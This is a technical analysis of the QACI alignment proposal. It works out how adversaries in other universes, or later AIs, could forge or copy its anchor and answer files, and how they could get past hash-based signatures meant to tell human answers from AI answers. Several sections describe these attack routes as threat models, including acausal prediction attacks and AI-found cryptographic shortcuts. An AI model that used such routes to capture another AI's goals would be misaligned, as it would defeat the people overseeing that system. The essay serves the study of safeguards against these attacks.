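(W_A × 2^-n) / (W_H × 2^-n) = W_A / W_H.

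A formula could instead keep only the best-matching world-states and rescale their weights to add up to 1. Both factors of 2^-n then become 1, and the odds are again W_A/W_H. The factor S, which compares the pasts of the real and the substituted world, lowers each side's weight by a further 2n bits. In the running example, the attacker's lead under QACI's steeper length penalty is 40 bits, or about 10^12 to 1, for any n. This is the same cancellation as with coin flips in a predictor's data.

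The file would protect QACI if branch weight counted against the attacker but not against the honest location. To the designers, their own file certainly exists, while the attacker's copy exists in one branch out of 2^n. But a formula could apply this rule only if our branch were already identified, and the file is supposed to identify it.

Leake's own standard for ignoring tiny weights doesn't distinguish the forged file from the honest one either, because it would rule out both. The dialogue treats anything exponentially unlikely as practically non-existent, which is why QACI's weight for later time steps falls only as the inverse square of the time.

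### What the published formula implies

For each pair of programs, Leake and Persson's formula keeps the matching world-states with the highest branch weight, δ, and multiplies by δ without rescaling. They note that the weights of all a file's locations typically add up to much less than 1, and they use the total to measure how well the formula has found the file. They rescale only the scoring functions obtained from the answers. They calculate δ from squared amplitudes, the usual quantum rule for probabilities, so n fair measurements contribute a factor of 2^-n.

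The honest location is at a further disadvantage because δ is the weight of a complete world-state, which includes the results of all other chance events that have left a record. Suppose our universe went through N fair quantum measurements before the file appeared, and the attacker's universe went through none. The file then occurs in 2^N of our world-states, each with a δ of 2^-(N+n). If they tie exactly, the formula keeps them all, and their total is 2^-n. If one is slightly likelier than the rest, the formula keeps only that one, and the honest location loses about N more bits. S also includes the weight of the past that the real and substituted worlds share, which is 2^-N, so even with a perfect tie the honest location loses at least N bits that the attacker doesn't.

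Leake and Persson wanted to avoid something like this, and they introduce their sketch of physics as one that gives our world-state a "hopefully non-exponentially-small" weight. A deterministic universe could have such a weight, but a branch of a quantum universe loses half its weight with every fair measurement, so a random file of n bits alone makes the weight exponentially small in n. N must be enormous for a planet with a long history. An attacker in a quiet world, deterministic except for one random field, would have a lead so large that 40 bits would be negligible.

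This looks like a repairable mistake. The formula could add up all the branches with the file in the same place and leave the weight of the shared past out of S. N would then drop out of the comparison, and the attacker would be back to its 40 bits.

### A mask instead of a random field

The attacker can also use a mask instead of the lucky branch, as in the toy world. It could fill an easily found field with zeros. QACI's sum includes a location program for every possible mask, so one of them turns the zeros into the real file, even though nobody in the attacker's world knows what the file contains.

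The mask adds about n bits to the program, which reduces the weight by 2n bits under Leake and Persson's squared length penalty. The table gives the number of bits each location loses because the file is n bits long, assuming the formula has the repair described above.

| Location | Program length (K) | Branch weight (δ) | Substitution (S) | Total | Total if δ is rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
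| Honest random file | 0 | n | 2n | 3n | 2n |
| Attacker's random field | 0 | n | 2n | 3n | 2n |
| Attacker's field of zeros, with mask | 2n | 0 | n | 3n | 3n |

Under the published rule, all three lose the same amount, and the attacker keeps its 40 bits with either forgery. Mixtures do no better or worse. If the attacker fixes half the field and randomises the other half, it still loses 3 bits of weight for every bit of the file.

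Whether the honest file or the mask leads depends on details that Leake and Persson probably did not choose with masks in mind. With the ordinary length penalty, the masked location would lose 2n bits and the honest file 3n, and the mask would lead by 20 + n bits. Every extra gigabyte of random data would then add eight billion bits to the attacker's lead. With the squared penalty and a rescaled δ, the mask would fall behind by n bits. But the attacker could then go back to the random field, which keeps its lead in every version.

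The one weakness of a field that always contains zeros is that when QACI inserts the question, it gets a world-state that the attacker's physics can never produce. Such a state has no future in which to find an answer, and a location without an answer adds nothing to the final score. The attacker can fix this by preparing a single quantum measurement that gives all zeros half the time and otherwise any string with equal probability, so that every substitute occurs in some branch. The all-zeros state then has a δ of one half, which reduces the attacker's lead by 1 bit. S multiplies the same one half by the average weight of the substitutes. That average is still 2^-n, because the weights of all the strings add up to 1, so S reduces the lead by only 1 more bit. The lead falls from 40 bits to 38.

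In this case, the program scrambles the question with the mask before writing it into the field, so the attacker couldn't read it. But the attacker doesn't need to read it if it leaves the same answer everywhere.

### Certified randomness

All of this is consistent with what cryptographers mean by unpredictable data. They want a string that no adversary can guess before it appears, and they can now get strong evidence that a string meets this standard even when it comes from a device they don't trust.

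In *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) obtained such evidence from Helios, a quantum computer built by Quantinuum. The experiment used 64 of Helios's 98 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A client, the party that wants random numbers, sent the machine a random circuit one layer at a time. The circuits contained 276 two-qubit gates. The last layer specified how to measure each qubit, and the machine had to return the resulting 64-bit string immediately.

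The client withheld the measurement instructions until the end to give an adversary very little time to cheat. An ordinary computer could in principle simulate the circuit and return a string that looks right but that the adversary had determined in advance, but it can't finish the simulation until it knows the measurement. The quantum computer held its state for about 0.9 seconds while the layers came in, then took 30 milliseconds on average to answer the final one. Light travels 9,000 km in 30 milliseconds, so an adversary more than 4,500 km from the client couldn't receive the instructions and return an answer in time, even with an infinitely fast computer. An adversary 3,000 km away would have 10 milliseconds left for the simulation.

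The client then checked at leisure whether the strings fitted the circuits. The test score is

XEB = 2^n × (average probability that the ideal circuit gives to the returned string) − 1,

where n is the number of qubits. Perfect samples from the circuits score about 1, and strings unrelated to the circuits score about 0. Liu and colleagues requested 23,651 samples, of which 53 missed the 40-millisecond deadline. They checked 11,961 on the Aurora supercomputer and got a score of 0.586. Since nobody knows a way to score so high in so little time without running the quantum circuit, and since the results of running it are random, the score gives a lower bound on the min-entropy of the strings.

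The researchers used the certified strings to improve a second, private source of poor random bits. That source needed less than half a bit of min-entropy per bit, whereas an earlier experiment with untrusted devices had needed at least 0.98. The argument assumes limits on the adversary's computing power only while the protocol is running, so the bits remain secure even if somebody later builds a much faster computer.

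A certificate of this kind guarantees that any string an adversary commits to beforehand will match with probability at most 2^-h, where h is the min-entropy. In many-worlds terms, the branches in which the guess is right have a total weight of at most 2^-h. The forger in another universe doesn't need to beat this bound. For an n-bit file, the forger's matching branch has weight 2^-n, which equals the bound for perfect randomness, and the honest file's branch has the same weight.

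QACI treats failures differently. A bank that checks a password sees one attempt in one branch, and nearly all the attacker's attempts fail. Liu and colleagues also count failures, scoring a late reply as zero so that a cheat can't improve its average by answering only when it has a good string. QACI searches all the branches and reads an answer only where the file matches. The failed branches reduce the attacker's weight through δ, but they reduce the honest location's weight equally. The time limit and the 4,500 km are irrelevant here, since the forger sends no reply.

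QACI still benefits from good random bits. If a computer used a fixed algorithm to stretch a 256-bit seed into a one-gigabyte file, it could produce only 2^256 files, and almost certainly none would be a readable question. No branch would then contain the person with the question, so the honest location would have no answer, while an attacker with a truly random field would have one. A certificate could exclude such a generator, but at the speed of the Helios experiment, a gigabyte of raw output would take more than three years.

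### Bargaining with the attackers

Leake mentions two ways to make the forgery harder. The first is to replace the fixed reference data with something like a table of web pages that a program fetches when the AI looks them up, so that the AI could in effect use the whole internet as its anchor. If the extra data were random, this would only increase n, but several linked records might do better if an attacker found it hard to reproduce the connections between them. The second is to tie the question to the world in which the AI acts, for example by also locating the AI's output. Leake and Persson doubt that this would do much against the failures that concern them.

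QACI's fallback is to include the attackers in the calculation and limit what they can gain. In a weighted average of the scoring functions, a 40-bit lead would leave the honest function with about one part in 10^12 of the weight. Leake and Persson instead tentatively suggest Rose, a bargaining rule that Diffractor designed to make threats less profitable.

Rose stands for "random-order surplus extraction". The simplest case has two people who can pay each other. Bob must choose between two actions. The first gives him $40 and Alice nothing, and the second gives them $30 each. Left alone, Bob takes the $40. Under Rose, Alice pays him $10 to choose the second action, so Bob ends up with $40 and Alice with $20. Now suppose Bob also has a button that costs Alice $100 and costs him nothing to press. Under an older rule, the cooperative-competitive value, Alice would pay Bob $70 to leave the button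 alone, because that rule starts from the outcome in which each side tries to do as well as possible relative to the other. Under Rose she still pays $10, because Bob has no reason of his own to press it. When both people have real choices, Rose averages the results of the two possible orders of moving.

Under Rose, Bob can still profit from a threat if he can arrange for Alice to suffer only when she refuses him what he wants, though his profit depends on what he gains from her compliance and not on how badly he could hurt her. Scoring functions also can't pay each other money. Without such payments, a game may have several Rose solutions, and Diffractor has not proved that there is always at least one.

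The bigger difficulty for QACI is that its locations have weights, while Diffractor's rule treats the parties as equals. In a bargain between two parties, a Rose solution is at least as good for each as a fair coin toss to decide who gets their favourite outcome (within the limits of what the other would accept before walking away). That guarantee would greatly benefit the people in the honest location. But if the coin were weighted to match the locations, it would favour the honest function about once in 10^12 tosses. If every location counted equally instead, an attacker could outvote the honest one by preparing a great many locations.

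A compromise might still take very little from the attacker. For example, an action could give the attacker everything it wants except one galaxy in a hundred billion, which would go to us. The attacker would lose 10^-11 on its scale from 0 to 1, and the honest function would gain, say, 0.9. Even a plain weighted average would choose this compromise if the attacker's lead were 30 bits, though not if it were 40. At 30 bits, the honest function's gain times its weight of about 10^-9 exceeds the attacker's loss.

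However, the attacker writes its own scoring function, so it could give a score of 0 to every action except its favourite. Any compromise would then score as badly for it as total defeat. Leake suggests giving less weight to extreme scores, giving each function a fixed number of votes to divide among the actions, or using something like quadratic voting, in which the credits needed rise with the square of the number of votes. These rules would make exaggeration less effective. To protect the honest location, a bargaining rule would also have to give it a substantial share despite its tiny weight, without rewarding attackers for making more copies. Rose was designed for a different problem, and nobody has shown that it can do this.

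## Large but partly guessable files, such as a copy of Wikipedia

A forger with quantum coins can match QACI's random file without knowing anything about Earth. But a forger who knows nothing about Wikipedia's authors can give a copy of Wikipedia only a tiny probability. QACI also uses files of this kind, and they might stop forgers that a purely random file can't.

### The two observation files

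Leake and Persson call these two files observations. Each would probably contain a full explanation of the plan, the AI's code, a dump of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, and a copy of a large language model. The designers would make one before the random file and the other between the random file and the AI's launch. In the dialogue, Leake says the later one mostly repeats the earlier one, with newer content.

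QACI's AI takes a single action and receives no stream of data, so these files have to tell it which of all computable worlds it is in and how it is being run. They also help to identify the person whose answers define its goal. For each combination of a universe and places for the files, the formula multiplies five weights:

weight = Ω(α) × K(ξ) × Loc(μ₁) × Loc(μ₂) × Loc(q).

Here α is the starting state of a universe, ξ is the information that the searches share, μ₁ and μ₂ are the earlier and later observations, and q is the random file. The formula searches the universe's history for μ₁, puts μ₁ back in its own place to recover the world-state that contained it, and then searches that state's future for q and μ₂.

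Leake wanted to search for q between the two observations, but the search always takes the earliest match in the stretch of time it is given. The formula therefore finds q and μ₂ separately and keeps a combination only if μ₂ lies in the future of q more than q lies in the future of μ₂. Leake admits this is a bit hacky.

All three files have to appear in the same universe and in the right order. An attacker elsewhere can't combine its own random field with our Wikipedia, so it has to forge the observations too.

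### How much information a gigabyte of Wikipedia contains

A long file can be easy to predict. The Hutter Prize is a contest to compress the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump from March 2006. Its page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. That is about a ninth of the original size, including the program that restores the text. Entrants may use less than 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs without those limits, and the best one in March 2026 did slightly better.

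| Compressor | Bytes, including the decompressor | Bits per byte of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000,000 | 8 |
| gzip, an ordinary compression program | 322,630,796 | 2.58 |
| fx2-cmix, the prize record | 110,793,128 | 0.89 |
| nncp, first in Mahoney's ranking | 107,261,318 | 0.86 |

The text therefore contains at most about 858 million bits of information, the same as a random 107-megabyte file. The true figure is lower by an unknown amount, and programmers are still trying to compress the text further with newer entries such as *cmix-obias*.

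Compressors save space by predicting. For example, Mahoney notes that "recognize speech" is much more likely than "reckon eyes peach". Somebody who already knows a lot about people can predict more. Tacconelli (2026) built a compressor called Nacrith around a language model and reduced the first 100 megabytes of the same dump to 0.94 bits per byte, compared with 1.17 for the best result in Mahoney's table. Nacrith needs about 500 megabytes of model weights, so it would do badly in a contest that counted them. An attacker hypothesis doesn't have to include them, because the inhabitants can train a model while their world runs. Tacconelli also tested a document published after the model's training data ended, and Nacrith compressed it to 0.72 bits per byte, so the model wasn't just remembering the text.

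A simulation of history could produce the file from far fewer bits than a compressor needs. If our world were deterministic, the honest hypothesis in the running example would produce all of Wikipedia with its 1,000 bits, since it only has to run history forward and read the right disk. If chance plays a part, it also needs the results of the chance events that influenced the text. Nobody knows how many bits those take, but they are very unlikely to take many more than the compressor's 858 million, because the chance that a code beats the true probabilities by at least k bits is at most 2^-k.

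The language model in the observation files is an extreme case. An ordinary compressor can barely shrink the model's weights, but anyone with the training text, the training program and the random seed could recompute them, provided the hardware gives repeatable results. Many gigabytes of weights may then add only a few thousand bits to what the other files already contain.

QACI's formula does penalise length, but for a different reason. It tests each observation the way it tests the random file, by inserting every possible string of the same length, even though nobody wants to ask a question there. Averaging over these substitutes lowers any location's weight by at least one bit for each bit in the file. A gigabyte file therefore lowers the weight of both the honest location and the forger's by at least 8 billion bits, however compressible the text is.

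### A file with a likely default

Compression records also don't measure how easy it is to guess a whole file in one attempt. Suppose a computer is meant to save 256 random bits, but half of all such computers lack the necessary chip and save a default string from the manual instead. Like the file that might hold a famous poem, the saved file has 1 + 256/2 = 129 bits of entropy but only 1 bit of min-entropy, so an attacker who can write only one string should write the default.

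The attacker in the running example can toss coins and has less to gain. The honest hypothesis accounts for the missing chips and assigns the default a probability of one half. The attacker can choose a probability for the default and spread the rest evenly over the random strings.

| Attacker's probability for the default | Lead if the file is the default | Lead if the file is random |
|---|---|---|
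| 0.5 | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| 0.9 | 20.8 bits | 17.7 bits |
| 0.999 | 21.0 bits | 11.0 bits |
| 1 | 21 bits | none; the hypothesis is discarded |

An attacker who bets everything on the default gains 1 bit, which equals the min-entropy, but loses everything half the time. A 20-bit lead is already enough, so there is no reason to take that risk. Even an attacker who wrongly believes that 999 computers in 1,000 lack the chip is still about 2,000 to 1 ahead when the file turns out to be random.

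The designers can repair this particular file by checking whether it is the default. If it is, they discard it and try again on another computer. They need two tries on average, and the final string has the full 256 bits of min-entropy. This works only for defaults they recognise. Wikipedia has no comparable check, because nobody can list the probabilities of all the encyclopedias our world might have written.

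### What the guessable part gives away

An attacker in another universe never sees the observation files, but it can reason about who would make them. Any civilisation that uses QACI will probably include an explanation of QACI, the code of its AI, and some large record of its knowledge. The attacker can simulate many civilisations, ignore those that never build anything like QACI, and copy the records of those that do.

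This makes the plan and the code a poor choice of anchor. Suppose that, given our physics and the location the honest hypothesis specifies, the probability that anybody would develop QACI and save an explanation of it there was only 1 in 2^50. The honest hypothesis then loses 50 bits on the explanation. An attacker that targets only users of QACI loses almost nothing, because all of its targets have such an explanation, so its lead grows from 20 bits to 70. A bridge rule that specified "the file that explains QACI" would recover some of the lost bits, but describing such a file would itself take bits. The AI may need to read the plan to make good guesses, but the designers could give it a copy that isn't used in the search.

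The encyclopedia further narrows the forger's target to a planet with our languages, wars and chemistry. The forger can deduce many of the details from one another and flip coins for the rest. Suppose a forger that simulates planets like ours can work out everything in the file except 10 million bits that depended on chance. It then has to produce 2^(10 million) versions in different branches, instead of 2^(8 billion). The honest hypothesis loses the same 10 million bits, so they don't affect the lead.

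The lead changes only where the forger's probabilities are worse than those of the honest hypothesis. A forger that had a good text compressor but couldn't simulate our history might need the full 858 million bits. If the honest hypothesis needed 10 million, that forger would fall behind by 848 million bits, more than it could plausibly save on the bridge rule. Wikipedia is thus a useful anchor against forgers that model Earth less well than the honest hypothesis does, though its unpredictability contributes nothing to this.

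### Linked records

Several records of the same world can test a forger's understanding more thoroughly than one record can. Suppose two files both reflect 100 bits of shared history, such as who won certain elections, and each also contains 50 bits of unrelated detail. The honest hypothesis loses 100 + 50 + 50 = 200 bits, because it only has to predict the election results once. A forger that treats the files as independent predicts the results separately for each file and loses 150 + 150 = 300 bits, which turns its 20-bit lead into an 80-bit deficit.

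The 100-bit difference is the mutual information of the two files, which is the average number of bits saved by predicting them together instead of separately. The difference grows with the number of files. With ten such files, the honest hypothesis loses 600 bits and the careless forger loses 1,500.

QACI has links of this kind, but some are very easy to imitate. For example, the later observation mostly repeats the earlier one, and a forger can copy a file without knowing anything about Earth. The link between a language model and its training text is harder to imitate, because a forger has to either repeat the training or treat the weights as noise.

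Leake and Persson's published formula doesn't give the honest hypothesis the full benefit of these links. It counts the laws of physics and the shared information ξ only once, but it calculates the weight of each later world-state from the start of the universe and also multiplies in the weight of the earlier state. The chance events behind μ₁ therefore count against the honest location once when the formula finds μ₁ and again when it finds μ₂ and q. A corrected version would use the probability of the later files given the earlier world-state.

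The shared information ξ can also help a forger. If the forger uses masks, as described for the random file, ξ can hold the text common to both observations, so that text counts only once for the forger too.

### A forger that understands the links

A competent forger would generate the two files together rather than independently. It would toss coins for the elections first, simulate what follows, and save the files that the simulated people write. It then loses 200 bits, just like the honest hypothesis, so its lead is back to 20. This adds nothing to the length of its hypothesis. The forger also doesn't need a separate planet for every possible history. It can run one simulation that uses quantum coin tosses, and each branch will contain one history with records that agree.

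More links don't help against this forger, however subtle they are, because an accurate simulation reproduces even links that the designers have never noticed. The forger fails only if its simulation is inaccurate enough. With a 20-bit lead, it can still succeed while giving the true records a probability up to a million times too low. That margin is small for a file the size of Wikipedia, since losing just one extra bit per million bytes would leave the forger 1,000 bits worse off over a gigabyte.

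Time may also be an obstacle for a forger. QACI's formula lowers the weight of a state that takes many steps to reach, once through the time penalty in δ and twice through S, the factor that compares pasts. A forger whose files appear a thousand times later than ours loses about 60 bits per file. Adding the two observation files to the random file triples this loss to about 180 bits, much more than the forger's 40-bit lead under QACI's steeper length penalty.

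The same rule would favour a forger that finished earlier. The steps in the formula are steps of a computer that runs an entire universe, and ours is enormous. A smaller universe might produce a civilisation and a good simulation of one planet in fewer steps than our universe took to produce Wikipedia. If it needed a thousandth as many, the forger would gain 180 bits. It isn't known which case is more realistic, so the extra files could help either side.

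### Mixing independent sources

Designers who worry that a source is faulty can combine it with others. One method is to add the files bit by bit, writing a 0 where two bits agree and a 1 where they differ. If any one file is perfectly random and independent of the rest, the result is perfectly random too, even if an attacker knows all the others.

Suppose the designers combine the files of 20 computers that each save the default half the time. If whether each computer lacks the chip is independent of the others, the result is predictable only when all 20 saved the default, which has a chance of about one in a million. The min-entropy rises from 1 bit to about 20 bits. If the computers came from one batch and either all have the chip or all lack it, the min-entropy is still 1 bit.

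Adding a random file to a structured file bit by bit protects against attackers who have to guess, but not against a forger that can flip coins, and it can destroy the structured file's advantage. Suppose a forger starts with a 20-bit lead over the honest hypothesis but loses 1,000 bits more than that hypothesis on the text of Wikipedia. If the designers put the text next to a random file, the forger's lead falls to −980 bits. If they instead add the two files bit by bit and keep only the result, it looks like pure noise. The forger can match it by flipping coins, without any knowledge of Wikipedia, so its lead stays at 20 bits.

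Designers should combine random sources with each other and keep records of the world beside them in readable form. The random sources should be independent, so that one failure doesn't affect the rest. The world records should instead depend on each other in ways that a forger finds hard to model.

### Pages fetched on demand

The table of web pages that Leake suggested as an obstacle to forgery would replace the fixed observation files. It would store each result and always return the same one afterwards, so the AI could treat the internet as an unchanging mathematical object.

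Such a table would give the AI access to more of the world than anybody could download in advance. A forger with only some pages prepared would fail if the AI requested a different one. Suppose the forger has 90 percent of all pages exactly right and no idea about the rest. If the AI requests 100 pages at random, the forger gets them all right with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, a loss of 15 bits. But a complete fixed copy would have tested every page. A forger that runs an accurate simulation can also answer any request by looking up the page in the simulation, just as the honest program looks it up in the real world.

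The search would also need a new definition, because it currently looks for a string of known length, and the length of a table that fills up as the AI runs isn't known. Pages fetched after the launch would come too late to serve as μ₁, which has to exist before the random file. They might also reflect things the AI had already caused, since a request to a web server is an action in the world. QACI depends on a sealed AI whose only useful influence is the one command it returns, and the dialogue concludes that security concerns probably make the idea unworkable.

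## Hashes and signatures against copied or computed data

The forgers considered so far have to produce the anchor without seeing it, but an AI built on Earth after the designers generate their file can read the file and copy it. A random gigabyte has 8 billion bits of min-entropy before the computer generates it, and none for anyone who has a copy.

The copy doesn't lose weight for being improbable either. It exists in the same branch as the original, so the bits that specify how the quantum events turned out count equally against both. Their relative weight then depends on how easy each one is to find. In the running example, the honest hypothesis uses 300 bits for our world and 700 for the bridge rule. If the later AI stores a copy somewhere that takes only 100 bits to describe, such as the most massive artificial object in the galaxy, the copy is 600 bits ahead, or 1,200 under QACI's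 steeper length penalty.

QACI's substitution test is only a minor obstacle for the AI. A program that writes the question over the copy alone produces a world in which the copy and the original disagree, and no branch matches that world. The AI can get around this with the same kind of quantum measurement that the forger used with the field of zeros, which reduces its lead by only 2 bits.

An AI could also forge the answer. The imagined world in which the person replies continues after the week, and somebody may launch an AI in it a year later. Leake expects such an AI to fill all the space it can reach with answer files whose formulas favour its own goals. This would gain it nothing in its own world. Its aim would be for the AI in our world to find its answers instead of the person's, which makes this an acausal prediction attack from a neighbouring branch.

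### The earliest match

QACI uses time order to defend against both kinds of copying. Leake and Persson's search takes each pair of location programs separately and keeps only the matching world-states with the highest weight. Weight falls with time, so these should be the earliest matches. If an AI overwrites the person's answer file ten years later, the search using the pair of programs that reads that file keeps the person's earlier answer and discards the AI's.

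A copy in a different place is harder to exclude, because a different pair of programs finds it and the copy is that pair's earliest match. The copy can then lose only through its lower weight, which is only slightly lower because the formula's inverse-square time penalty counts from the start of the universe. If every year takes the same number of steps, ten more years in a universe 13.8 billion years old lower the weight by a few billionths of a bit. An AI that waits until the universe is ten times as old loses about 20 bits, including the effect on S, the factor that compares pasts, but this is small compared with a lead of 1,200 bits.

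The published formula can penalise late copies much more heavily if branches have unequal weights, because it also counts the chance events between the original and the copy. But counting those events is the same defect that gives an attacker in a quiet universe its enormous lead, so fixing it would also remove this protection.

Comparing all the programs and keeping only the earliest match overall would not help, because some program with a suitable mask can extract the file from the first moments of the universe, before anyone generated it.

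Leake also places the whole interval before the AI's launch. The dialogue suggests identifying the AI by another file and requiring that file to come after the answer, which would rule out anything the AI writes later. In the published formula, the second observation file marks the launch, but it only has to come after the question file. The answer lies in the imagined world, where the formula doesn't include a launch check, so the earliest match is the only protection there. A later AI can also satisfy the required order of the three real files by writing new copies of them in that order.

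### What the signature covers

The designers know the contents of the question file but not the answer. The formula therefore has to evaluate how easily a program can find each possible answer in the imagined world. Without some distinguishing mark, it would favour the strings that are easiest to find, such as a long row of zeros, which any blank disk contains.

Leake's remedy is to sign the answer by adding, after the person's text, a long cryptographic hash of the text and of some information closely tied to our world. A hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length string that looks random, and the same input always gives the same string. The formula searches only for texts followed by the right hash. Random matter would almost never contain such a text by accident.

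The formula finds the original random file, which is already distinctive, and replaces it with the question. The question needs no signature because the formula doesn't have to find it.

QACI's signature has no secret key, unlike the digital signatures that browsers use to check websites. Anyone with the text, the other input and enough computing power can produce it, so it doesn't show who signed. Its protection depends entirely on how hard the function is to compute, and Leake and Persson therefore set several requirements for that function.

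### Too slow for programs, fast enough for people

Leake and Persson's first demand is that the signature function take longer to compute than a correct location program has time for. Otherwise, a program could find an unsigned formula followed by blank space on some computer, compute the right signature, and use it as a mask on the blank space so that the formula appears to be signed. The program would pass the substitution test, since it can apply the same calculation in reverse when it writes. Storing the signature as a mask would lower the program's weight by about 4 billion bits, but computing it lengthens the program by only a short piece of code.

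The formula's penalty for running time may be too weak for this. It divides a location's weight by the number of steps, so a function that takes 2^60 steps adds a penalty of at most 60 bits. The added penalty may be far smaller, because every location program also has to write out the rest of the world. If that takes one step for each of the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, or about 2^266 steps, another 2^60 make no noticeable difference. Counting only the steps beyond those needed to write out the world would restore the 60-bit penalty.

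Leake and Persson also want the function to require too much computation for the AI, even if it finds a superintelligently clever shortcut, but little enough for people to compute it outside the AI. These two requirements conflict. If the designers' computer takes a day to sign an answer, an AI with the same hardware can also sign one in a day. The AI needs only one signature, because it can then copy the signed file any number of times.

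The function should also be collision-resistant, which means nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Otherwise an AI might find a text of its own that matches a signature the person had already computed.

Leake and Persson suggest using a function that needs a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary computers. This would work quite well against location programs, which are deterministic and run on an ordinary Turing machine. If the best ordinary method takes 2^1000 steps, a program that uses it loses about 734 bits, even after the allowance for copying the world. The function would have to give the same result every time, so random samples like those from the Helios experiment would not work.

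The restriction on the AI is less convincing. The first AI is supposed to build a better one, and nothing in the suggestion prevents that successor, or a rival AI in the imagined world, from using a quantum computer. Or the rival might just take over the machine that the person used for signing. Attackers in other universes can have quantum computers too, since QACI's prior runs its worlds on a quantum machine.

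A conventional digital signature would be another way to separate people from later AIs. The person would sign with a secret key, and the formula would accept any answer that can be verified with the matching public key. If the person erased the secret key at the end of the week, a later AI would have to break the scheme or recover the key from a surviving trace. A location program could still contain the key, but a 256-bit key would lower the program's weight by 512 bits.

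Leake lists the compute-intensive hash among QACI's open problems. One alternative in the dialogue is to require the location programs to be agents trying to find the file in the way the designers want. That would need a formal definition of such an agent, and it would deliberately bring agents into a part of the formula that now contains only programs.

### Committing to a file in advance

Designers can also use a hash to fix an anchor before they reveal it, which cryptographers call a commitment. They toss 256 coins, put the results in front of the file, hash the two together and publish the hash. Later they reveal the results and the file, and anyone can check the hash by recomputing it.

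A good commitment is hiding, which means nobody can feasibly work out the file from the published hash. It is also binding, which means the designers can't feasibly find a second file and set of coin flips that fit the same hash. Such pairs exist because there are far more possible files than 256-bit hashes, but finding two inputs with the same hash should take about 2^128 attempts.

*CIP 0190*, a proposed standard for the Cardano blockchain, describes how a hash on a permanent public ledger shows that some content existed by a certain time. Recording an anchor's hash this way would make it harder for an AI or the designers to pass off a different file as the original, because people could check the file against the ledger.

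The record does not distinguish the original from a copy, because both have the same hash. It dates the contents, but a location program has to find one particular place where they are stored. Secrecy can delay copying, but QACI's formula contains the file, so anyone who obtains the formula can copy the file.

The formula could contain only the hash and search for any file that matches it. But about one file in 2^256 would match a 256-bit hash, so there would be roughly 2^(8 billion − 256) matching one-gigabyte files. An attacker with enough time could construct one without seeing the original.

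### Hashing a guessable file

A hash looks random even when the file it was computed from is easy to guess. Suppose the anchor is one of four words, and a toy hash function turns each word into 8 bits.

| Word | Probability | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| river | 1/2 | 10110100 |
| stone | 1/4 | 01101001 |
| cloud | 1/8 | 11000111 |
| apple | 1/8 | 00011010 |

The word has 1.75 bits of entropy and 1 bit of min-entropy, and so does its hash. An attacker who knows the list can hash all four words and guess 10110100, the most likely hash, and will be right half the time. The other 252 strings of 8 bits never occur.

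A longer dictionary has the same weakness. If the anchor is one of a million equally likely phrases, its 256-bit hash has only about 20 bits of min-entropy. A computer that can hash a billion phrases per second could try them all in a millisecond. Repeating the hash a million times for each phrase would increase this to about 17 minutes. Websites that store hashed passwords have the same problem. Dodd's (2025) *Hash-Dependent Passwords and Memory Hard Functions* explains that specialised chips have made repeated hashing ineffective, so experts now recommend functions that need a lot of memory as well as computation.

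The coin flips in a commitment prevent this kind of search, since the attacker would have to guess them along with the phrase. But this protection ends when the designers reveal the flips.

Hashing can make an anchor worse. A copy of Wikipedia is useful against forgers that can't simulate our history. But if the designers replace the text with its 256-bit hash, such a forger can guess the hash at random and lose only 256 bits, about as many as the honest hypothesis loses. The forger then regains its original lead, as it does when designers mix the text with a random file.

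### Attackers with unlimited time

The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so a function that takes a thousand years to compute is no obstacle for a hypothesis under that prior, though it is a serious one for an AI on Earth. A program that tries every possible input until one matches a given hash is short, and it has the same weight whether it finishes in a second or after 10^100 years.

QACI penalises slow worlds, but the penalty for extra computation depends on how long it takes relative to the world's existing history. Suppose an attacker's universe runs for 10^100 steps before its inhabitants compute a signature that takes 10^30 more. This lengthens its history by one part in 10^70 and reduces its weight by far less than a billionth of a bit. Leake holds that a polynomial amount of computation counts as doing something, while an exponential amount is more like obtaining the result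 by magic. The inverse-square rule doesn't enforce that distinction, since a universe with a long enough history can include a very long search.

A stricter speed penalty wouldn't necessarily help, because the honest hypothesis has to simulate our world, including the computer that signs the answer, so it includes the computation too. The attacker is at a disadvantage only if it needs more steps than the honest hypothesis, for example because it must search for a secret key that people already have. An attacker that simulates Earth in detail also has the key in the branch where the simulated people generate the same one.

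### Whether a hard function stays hard

Hardness is therefore useful mainly against AIs on Earth, and relying on it means assuming limits on what they will be able to work out. Cryptographers generally trust a function because many people have tried to break it and failed. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses that those people had missed.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US government standard and is meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field. The attack reduces the expected work needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38,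 a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the original security.

The same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (one in which both sides share the same key). The full AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and the weakened version uses 7. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but still far from practical, because the attacker needs encryptions of 2^105 chosen texts. Gains against the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon were less than tenfold.

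Suppose a designer chose a signing function that should take an AI's hardware a thousand years to compute. A tenfold speedup would cut that to a century, an 800-fold speedup to 15 months, and one as large as the improvement against HAWK to about eight minutes. The comparison is loose, because these attacks recover secret keys or target reduced ciphers, whereas QACI needs a function that is slow to compute.

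The cryptographer Matthew Green gives a reason to expect such differences in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*. Symmetric ciphers are deliberately messy, so extra intelligence may not help much in breaking them. Public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure that makes a calculation easy in one direction and hard in the other, and few people have searched those structures thoroughly. The HAWK attack used known tools more thoroughly, without fundamentally new mathematics. Hash functions are closer to the messy kind, which is encouraging for an ordinary hash. A function that only quantum computers can evaluate quickly probably needs more structure for them to exploit, and that structure might also help an AI find a shortcut on an ordinary computer.

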